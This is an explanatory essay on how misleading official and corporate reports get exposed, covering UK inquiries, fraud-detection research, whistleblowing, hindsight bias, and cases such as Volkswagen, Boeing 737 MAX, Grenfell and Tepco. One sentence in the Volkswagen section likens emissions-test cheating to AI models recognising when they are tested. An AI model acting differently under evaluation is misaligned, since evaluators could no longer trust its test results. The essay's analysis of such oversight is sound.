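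In December 2025 Tom Morrison, a Liberal Democrat MP, moved an amendment to the Public Office (Accountability) Bill to let inquiries send directions to intelligence officials or their heads on the same basis as to other public bodies, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2025). The following month the government twice withdrew the bill from its next Commons debate. The minister, Alex Davies-Jones, insisted that the agencies had never had a carve-out, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate* (2026). In the same debate, also carried by Westminster Brief, a critic accused the prime minister of making different promises to campaigners and the agencies.

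Under the July settlement, the agencies must notify inquiries as other public bodies do, but this duty falls on the agency and its head, not on each officer. An officer with relevant secret information gives it to the head, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head can withhold it if someone has applied to a court or the inquiry to restrict disclosure, or has asked a minister to convert the investigation into a statutory inquiry. If there is an application to restrict disclosure, the inquiry still gets as much of the material as it needs to rule on the application.

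This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, and it puts a named person at legal risk for withholding them. It also adds a level to the reporting chain at the point where the Manchester inquiry found a problem. After consulting the agency, the chair of a statutory inquiry could still direct an intelligence officer to provide secret information, so the extra level can sometimes be avoided.

The Commons approved the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026. Lawless reported that the Lords were expected to approve it within weeks, but they scheduled its second reading for September 1. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, last updated on November 26, listed a Lords version dated October 21 as the current text, so the duty was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. The Labour MP Valerie Vaz said the government also plans to extend the duty to investigations of police misconduct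 and serious healthcare incidents, among others (Vaz, in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*).

### What inquiries cost and whether anyone acts on them

Britain had a record 27 public inquiries under way in December 2025. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 63 launched in the 20 years since 2005, compared with 41 in the 20 years before. The average cost rose from £8.2 million for inquiries between 2005 and 2014 to £69.4 million over the next ten years.

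A few very large inquiries can raise an average like that, and such inquiries are not entirely new. The inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings in Northern Ireland, which began in 1998, cost nearly £200 million. But the total is also too low, because it leaves out what public bodies spend on responding to inquiries. By the time of the study, the Covid-19 inquiry had cost more than £192 million, and the UK government had spent another £100 million responding to it. Legal staff are the largest item in inquiries' own budgets, at about a third.

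Delays can defeat part of an inquiry's purpose. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, largely because it and the Metropolitan Police disagreed about what to disclose and how witnesses should give evidence. The department responsible had seven secretaries of state during the seven years of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, so a minister who receives a report may never have promised to act on it.

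Giving people a fair chance to answer criticism also takes time. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that Williams had hoped to finish in December 2025, but in November participants learned that warning letters would not go out until January. An inquiry cannot skip this stage, because the people it criticises have no trial in which to defend themselves and may be able to correct a mistake before it ruins a career.

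Ministers decide whether to start an inquiry, and they may be reluctant to investigate their own departments. Public pressure can also push them into announcing an inquiry before they have worked out its purpose. McKee and colleagues note that victims of the Post Office and infected blood scandals got inquiries only after long campaigns and several earlier investigations. Public auditors can investigate without waiting for a minister's decision.

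Inquiries also have a poor record of getting their recommendations adopted. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining the hospital where a nurse convicted of murdering babies had worked, reviewed 29 inquiries since 1994. Public bodies had adopted 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, or less than 22%. Some of the others may have been impractical or out of date. But a House of Lords committee concluded that deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire might have been avoided if the government had followed the recommendations of an inquiry, years earlier, into deaths in Bristol.

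As with SIGAR's audits, a low adoption rate for recommendations is weak evidence that inquiries are bad at finding out what happened. But it does weaken the argument that inquiries justify their cost by preventing the next disaster, since prevention depends on somebody acting on the recommendations.

### The case for something quicker

The Hillsborough panel reported in under three years and did more to change the public record than two decades of legal proceedings had. The work suited a panel because the main question was what the files contained. Both versions of the edited statements survived, so no witness had to remember what had been changed. The panel also had advantages that a new one might lack. Earlier investigations had already gathered much of the evidence, and the government had told public bodies to open their archives. South Yorkshire Police had also kept the first drafts,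 without which the panel could not have compared the versions.

McKee and colleagues want ministers to decide what an inquiry is for before choosing its form from a published range of options. Learning lessons for future policy may call for experts and a few months of work, while a dispute about who knew what may need a long forensic inquiry with sworn witnesses. This seems right, although the two purposes are hard to separate at the start. When ministers set up the Post Office inquiry in 2020, they expected it to draw lessons from a civil case that had already shown the software to be unreliable. The evidence about lawyers and executives turned out to be at least as important.

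Inquiries can also save time by publishing in stages. Williams published his findings on victims and compensation as soon as they were ready because he wanted the human impact at the front of his report, as he explained in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to that volume. He asked for written responses by October 10, 2025, three months after publication. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepted that recommendation and answered the others. Infected Blood Inquiry chair Brian Langstaff went further and kept his inquiry open after its final report to monitor what the government did about it, which his terms of reference happened to allow.

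The candour bill could strengthen the quicker options by letting panels that meet its conditions direct public bodies to produce evidence, with prison as a possible penalty for obstruction. These panels would depend less on the bodies' goodwill, but victims would still have to trust them. McKee and colleagues found that low trust in government has made the statutory inquiry look like the only kind worth having. The main sub-postmasters' campaign group at first refused to take part in the Post Office inquiry, partly because it could not compel witnesses.

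## Who usually exposes misleading reports, and how many are never exposed?

People can study only the scandals in which concealment failed at some point. This creates selection bias, an error that arises when the cases available for study differ systematically from the rest. For example, if South Yorkshire Police had shredded the first drafts of its officers' Hillsborough statements, nobody could have counted the changes, and historians might now remember only a failure of crowd control.

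A list of known scandals cannot show how often oversight works, because it includes only the misleading reports that someone exposed. If officials sent a legislature 100 misleading reports and investigators exposed 20, a historian studying those 20 could not tell from them whether 80 others had gone undetected or none had. A growing list could mean better oversight or more misconduct. The list can also give a false idea of which methods work. If reports that leave a paper trail are easier to expose, many of the known cases will include damning emails, and a reader may conclude that such emails usually survive.

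Known cases also leave out the scandals that oversight prevents, as when an auditor gets a department to correct a draft or the threat of an audit keeps an author honest.

### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

Some of the best evidence on who exposes misleading reports comes from research on companies' reports to investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) tried to identify who first exposed each large US corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. Lawyers file such suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so an important fraud is unlikely to emerge without one. The researchers kept only suits against companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed those that looked frivolous, which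 left 216. Almost all of these were settled without any admission of guilt, so strictly speaking they are alleged frauds.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure. This was not always the person the press made famous. At the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive widely called the Enron whistleblower. The company's own management or board revealed the problem in 64 cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis, and other people exposed the remaining 152.

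| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short-sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| The press | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

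The figure for short-sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, is the least certain. The researchers identified only five directly and inferred the other 17 from unusually heavy betting against a company before its fraud became public. The employees' share may be too low, because some journalists probably got secret tips from insiders. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger penalties, the press's share rose to 23.5% and the auditors' fell to 7.4%.

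These shares measure where exposure came from and are a poor guide to how reliable any one person is. All 216 companies had an auditor with access to the books, but the auditor was the first to expose the fraud in only 16 (7%). Employees were first in 26, but those companies had many employees, and most of those who knew something kept quiet.

### Why a formal duty was not enough

The SEC, the US securities regulator, has a duty to protect investors from fraud but generally has to look for it from outside the company. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence while doing their jobs. An industry regulator, for example, may notice false financial statements during an inspection about something else. Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information raised a potential detector's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, the prospect of a financial reward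 by 23, and the prospect of a better career by 11.5. When they weighted cases by size, access no longer made a clear difference, perhaps because a very large fraud is worth investigating from outside.

Auditors had both access and a duty, so something else must explain their poor record. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client in the same year or soon afterwards, whereas auditors lost about 15% of clients whose frauds somebody else exposed and about 5% of large clients in general. The gap is large, although the sample contains only 16 auditors who exposed a fraud. There was no clear sign that they gained new clients in return. Until 2002, managers commonly chose their company's auditor, so auditors who reported managers were often reporting the people who had hired them.

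The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let independent directors choose the auditor and barred auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% before the reforms to 24% afterwards. Other things changed at the same time, including auditors' fear of being sued, so it is unclear from the figures which change mattered. The figures suggest that people with a formal duty perform it more often when they have less to lose by doing so. SIGAR similarly had less to lose because it was independent of the agencies it audited.

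### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Estimating how many frauds stay hidden requires a group of companies whose frauds come to light for reasons unrelated to how well they were hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the clients of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large US public companies. Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and brought down Andersen, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short-sellers were also searching these companies for the next Enron.

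The researchers considered only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001, and counted how much of it came out between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred misconduct that was already under way. Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that ordinary scrutiny exposes it. Assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. Then:

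share exposed among other companies = F × d

share exposed among former Andersen clients = F × 1

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes *F*, which nobody knows, and leaves *d*. There were 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimate of *d* |
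|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts the company had to correct | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Fraud detected through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate, which combines the top two rows, is that ordinary scrutiny detects about one fraud in three (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45). They preferred those rows because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but might never discover, for example, that a company had concealed a price-fixing deal. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on corrected accounts, which make up 168 of the 189 cases, and a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud. Combining all four rows gives 0.38.

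The estimated detection rate depends heavily on the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the rate would be 0.5 instead of 0.33. The researchers compared the groups on eight measures from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. When they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, the difference between the groups had largely disappeared.

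The extra scrutiny almost certainly missed some fraud, which would make the true detection rate lower than a third. If it exposed only 80% of the fraud among Andersen's former clients, the true rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27. The Enron scandal also made people more suspicious of other companies, so the rate in ordinary times was probably lower still. The researchers therefore treat a third as an upper limit. However, the estimate could also be too low, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting debatable accounts that an earlier auditor had reasonably accepted. Those corrections would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was.

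The detection rate also gives an estimate of how common fraud is. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

3.39% ÷ 0.332 ≈ 10.2%

The confidence interval runs from 7% to 14%. Using the detection rate for securities fraud lawsuits, 0.47, would have given an estimate of 7.2%. The researchers' estimates have also changed over time. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put detection at a quarter and fraud at one large company in seven. The exact share is uncertain, but in every version ordinary scrutiny misses roughly half of the misconduct or more.

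### From company accounts to government reports

There seems to be no comparable estimate for reports to governments, and it would be a mistake to apply the one-third figure to them. Company accounts have to follow detailed rules, an auditor checks them every year, and investors can make money by finding errors. A report that a war is going well has no such rules to follow, and investors can't trade on its errors. But governments have permanent auditors with a right to read files, opposition politicians who gain from exposing failures, and freedom of information laws like the one used to obtain the Afghanistan Papers. Detection is probably rarer when reports are vague or secret, because fewer people then have both the evidence and a reason to use it.

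The finding about access and motive is more useful than the percentage. In the Post Office case, the sub-postmasters had a strong motive to speak up but no access to the information until they sued. Fujitsu's engineers had that access but little to gain from speaking up.

A legislature could also produce its own estimate by having a public auditor choose 50 departmental reports at random, including ones that nobody had complained about, and check them as thoroughly as the VA's auditors checked the waiting times in Phoenix. If ten proved misleading and three of those had already been exposed, the estimated detection rate would be 30%. With numbers this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a useful estimate would need a much larger sample. The auditor would also miss some misleading reports, so even a precise estimate would tend to overstate the share that ordinary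 oversight catches.

### What whistleblowers risk and gain

Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in detail. The employee stayed anonymous in ten. In the other 17, 82% of the employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many also moved to another industry or another town. George Galatis, an engineer who reported safety problems at the power company Northeast Utilities, said he would not do it again. By contrast, most journalists put their names to the story, and three years later only 6% had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26% of similar colleagues.

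The 82% figure comes from the whistleblowers' own allegations and isn't compared with what happened to colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom probably also lost their jobs when the company got into trouble. Some employees may have been fired first and then spoken out in revenge. But people who expected the worst treatment presumably stayed silent and are missing from the sample, so the risk to a typical employee could be even greater than these cases suggest.

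The best evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets people who reveal fraud against the government collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. The law matters most in industries that sell a great deal to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds (about seven of 17) and 14% of the others (about 19 of 135). The numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

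The researchers tested some other explanations. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to speak up, which counts against the idea that healthcare workers did so simply because they faced closer regulation. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but the difference remained after allowing for this. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. Whistleblowers in three settled cases received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such cases took five to ten years.

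Legal protection had less visible effect. Sarbanes-Oxley made it illegal to fire employees for reporting fraud and required companies to set up confidential channels for complaints, but employees' share of exposures fell from 18% to 13%. Most of that fall reflects the rise in the auditors' share. Leaving auditors out, the employees' share barely changed, from about 19% before the reforms to 17% after. Protecting whistleblowers' jobs cannot stop colleagues from shunning them, and it does not help if the company goes bankrupt.

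Rewards of this kind would be hard to extend to most official reports. An employee who reveals a false hospital bill receives a share of the money the government recovers. There is no such money to share when an official shows that a war report was too optimistic. A legislature could pay a fixed sum instead, but someone would have to decide how much an honest report was worth.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

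After a misleading report is exposed, an investigator has to judge its author fairly while already knowing how events turned out. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes a classic experiment on this bias. Students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the result. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence giving one of the four outcomes as what had really happened.

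Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also had this effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. Across 24 such comparisons using several stories, learning of an outcome always made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats.

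Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. The average distortion was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess what people who did not know the result had said. An inquiry has a similar task, since it has to work out how things looked to an official before the disaster. Later experiments have repeatedly found hindsight bias, though the effect is often modest, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

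Outcome bias is a separate error, in which a person knows how risky a decision was but still thinks worse of it because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor chose a bypass operation that would probably relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the doctor's decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students knew the odds in both cases, so misjudging the risk could not explain the difference.

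The original experiment had a very small sample of twenty students, each of whom saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The gap in ratings between the two endings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said the outcome should not count gave lower ratings when the patient died.

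### Judging an author by what was knowable

Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what a decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from the outcome, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide that knowledge. For example, a bridge collapse makes it more likely that somebody had seen cracks, which is a good reason to open the files. Once the investigator can see what information the author had, the collapse adds much less evidence about what the author knew.

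The investigator can start by establishing the date of the report and excluding anything nobody could have known by then, while keeping evidence that was available but unread. Dyck and colleagues similarly dropped 14 cases because the company could not have foreseen its poor results when it made an optimistic statement. For Challenger, the erosion records and the Thiokol engineers' objections would count, but tests done after the accident would not. Feynman's criticism of NASA's 1 in 100,000 estimate meets this standard because he could have made it before the launch, using the records of earlier rockets and engines. The shuttle's later flight record supports his criticism but cannot show what managers should have known in January 1986.

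The file also has to include the reassuring evidence from the time and the warnings that were not followed by harm. If engineers had raised 40 equally serious alarms that year and 39 had proved harmless, ignoring the fortieth would be more understandable than ignoring the only one. The inquiry could copy Fischhoff's design and give the file, with names and other clues removed, to specialists who do not know what happened. If they would have reported a one-in-ten risk and the author reported none, the author's confidence was unwarranted. This would be difficult for a famous disaster, because specialists might recognise it, but it could work for the less familiar parts.

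Governments seldom set up commissions to investigate decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey observe, so even a careful inquiry usually examines only reports that were followed by a bad outcome. An engineer who calls a dangerous dam safe will probably never face an inquiry if the dam holds. To find such misleading reports, a public auditor would have to check some that were not followed by a disaster.

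## How have governments found out that companies' safety assurances were misleading?

Regulators approve cars, aircraft and building materials largely on evidence the manufacturers supply. In each of the four cases below, people at the company had evidence against its assurances at least seven years before the public learned of it.

| Company | Its contrary evidence dated from | The public learned of it in | How it came out |
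|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 2006 | 2015 | Researchers tested cars on the road |
| Boeing | 2012 | 2019 | Investigators obtained internal documents |
| Arconic, a cladding maker | 2004 | 2020–21 | A public inquiry obtained fire test results |
| Tokyo Electric Power | Late 1980s | 2002 | An inspector wrote to the regulator |

The Volkswagen case began with a check on cars that nobody had complained about, whereas the Boeing and Arconic documents became public only after people had died.

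### Volkswagen

Volkswagen began selling "clean diesel" cars in the United States in 2008. Each year's models needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showing that they met the limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Manufacturers do most of the testing themselves, and the EPA repeats some of it. Volkswagen also had to disclose any device that changed how the emission controls worked, but it did not disclose software that made the controls less effective outside of tests.

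In the official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators use the same pattern every time so that they can compare cars, but this also makes a test easy to detect. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not meet the new American limits with a diesel engine that customers would want to buy. They used software that monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and on the road it cut them back.

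A laboratory result is evidence of how a car behaves on the road only if the car works the same way in both places. If regulators thought that one car model in 20 contained software that made it behave differently during tests, a model that passed would still have a one-in-20 chance of containing it, because models with the software pass as reliably as those without it. A hundred more passes would not lower that chance, even if they came from a laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer. AI models that can recognise when somebody is testing them raise the same difficulty.

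The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed in ordinary American driving. It expected them to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the engineers had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

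Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. They drove set routes typical of Californian cities and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also took the official test in the California air regulator's laboratory (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*).

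Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car tested, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Three cars are a tiny sample, but a broken part would probably have made the Volkswagens fail in the laboratory too, and the BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

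The engineers published their results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers or accusing anyone of cheating. Cars can emit more on the road than in the laboratory for innocent reasons. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) described later research that found diesel vehicles emitted about 50% more than the tests permitted and attributed this to weaknesses in the tests. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent explanations for more than a year, blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still far too high.

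The EPA and the Californian regulator finally got the truth from Volkswagen by threatening its sales. They refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the software, against management's instructions, and the company formally admitted it in early September. The EPA told the public on September 18, which was 16 months after the engineers had reported.

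About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, in addition to larger settlements with owners and regulators. Investigators used company documents and employees' accounts to establish who had known about the software.

### Boeing 737 MAX

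The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. This system is called delegated certification. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every design decision itself, and flying became very safe while it delegated work this way. But the employees who represent the FAA are paid by the company whose designs they approve.

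The FAA certified the first 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of an aircraft from the 1960s, on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Boeing marketed it as an update that would need little extra pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

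The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

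In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the test.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manual. At the time, he understood that it would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers then extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. In November Forkner saw it operating at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Other FAA staff had learned of the change while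 test-flying the aircraft, but that group had not. Its report on training left MCAS out, and most 737 MAX pilots first heard of the software after the Lion Air crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened an investigation into the 737 MAX in 2019. It interviewed at least two dozen Boeing and FAA employees and collected about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing had given Forkner's messages to federal prosecutors early that year, but the FAA did not receive them until October.

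The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their conclusions in September 2020 in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed five things, including production pressure, a culture of concealment and the conflicted position of the employees who represented the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). AirInsight (2020) reported that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns its staff raised about MCAS. The committee also obtained an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

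Chairs Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). In December 2018 the FAA's own staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the employees who act for it and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

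### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, as Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud.

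Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the Justice Department decided not to prosecute, in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and required no independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

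The Fifth Circuit court of appeals denied the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. In May, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported that the court had also refused to rehear the case. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reported that payments from a $444.5 million fund for the families were then due to begin.

Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, and they had reason to worry because a jury had acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. The word "unknowingly" in his message supports his account that engineers had not told him about the change, even though the message looks like a confession. To convict him, jurors would have had to find that he deliberately kept quiet afterwards. Boeing's assurance was misleading whatever he intended, because other people at the company knew exactly what the software did.

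### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's first report, in 2019, found that the flames climbed so fast mainly because of the cladding, a layer of panels that builders had recently added to the walls (Fox, *What has the final Grenfell report concluded about the construction industry?*). The panels, made by Arconic, had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

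Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to a wall or fold them into trays, called cassettes, and hang them. In 2004 Arconic had both forms tested, and the cassettes burned far more fiercely. It did not give these results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private company that certifies building products. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered the panels in general and described their fire performance favourably. The Grenfell Tower inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that Arconic had thereby caused the BBA to make statements Arconic knew were "false and misleading", according to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* notes that the inquiry considered the panels extremely dangerous in cassette form, the form used on the tower.

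Two manufacturers of insulation, which lay behind the panels, misled customers about their tests in other ways:

- Celotex failed a large-scale fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, it put fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall, and the wall passed. The published test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.
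- Kingspan passed a test in 2005 with one particular design of wall. It used that result for years to sell its insulation for tall buildings of any design, even after it had changed the product and later tests had gone badly.

The Celotex report was false by omission, because a wall built from its description would have differed from the one tested. Kingspan did pass a test but applied the result far too widely. The inquiry described Celotex's conduct as a "dishonest scheme" and found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers, according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*. Arconic has denied that it hid information or sold an unsafe product.

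Architects, contractors and local councils' building inspectors relied on the certificates, which made each later check seem less necessary. Some inspectors approved work without examining the tests. The BBA earned its income from the manufacturers it certified, and the inquiry found that it had not managed the conflict between keeping customers and being rigorous. The Building Research Establishment, which ran many of the fire tests, was a government laboratory until 1997. ARCH quotes the inquiry's view that privatisation exposed the Establishment to "unscrupulous product manufacturers".

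The certifiers' commercial interests can be only part of the explanation. The BBA did not have Arconic's worst results, and even a certifier with no need for customers could have missed them if it had accepted whatever the manufacturer sent. The government also had a warning from a fire test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but it kept the results confidential. According to the International Bar Association's *Grenfell report*, Moore-Bick found that ministers had resisted calls to tighten the rules while they tried to reduce regulation.

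The 2004 test results became public about 16 years later, in the inquiry's hearings, because the inquiry could compel companies to produce documents. When the final report appeared, more than seven years after the fire, police were still investigating and nobody had faced criminal charges over the cladding. Moore-Bick recommended that manufacturers be required to give a new construction regulator a product's full testing history, including failed tests. The government accepted the recommendation in February 2025.

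### Tokyo Electric Power

On July 3, 2000, Kei Sugaoka wrote to the Japanese government alleging that Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco) had falsified records of cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Sugaoka had inspected the plant's reactors for General Electric, a Tepco contractor. According to NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, one crack was in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from the steam before it reaches the turbine, and Tepco had edited a video to hide the repair.

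Sugaoka signed the letter and gave his address. Nuclear Engineering International noted that his was the first disclosure under a new law meant to protect people who reported wrongdoing at nuclear plants. But in late 2000 the regulator gave his name to Tepco. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported that this broke the government's own policy, and that officials had been claiming publicly that protecting his identity was a priority.

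The regulator took two years to confirm what Sugaoka had reported. NIRS says officials did almost nothing about the case. *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, in the trade publication Modern Power Systems, reported that they did follow it up, but that Tepco had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment. Both accounts may be partly true. The regulator belonged to a ministry that also promoted nuclear power, and it was asking the accused company for the evidence. GE, which had its own records, eventually cooperated with the investigation and suspended four employees.

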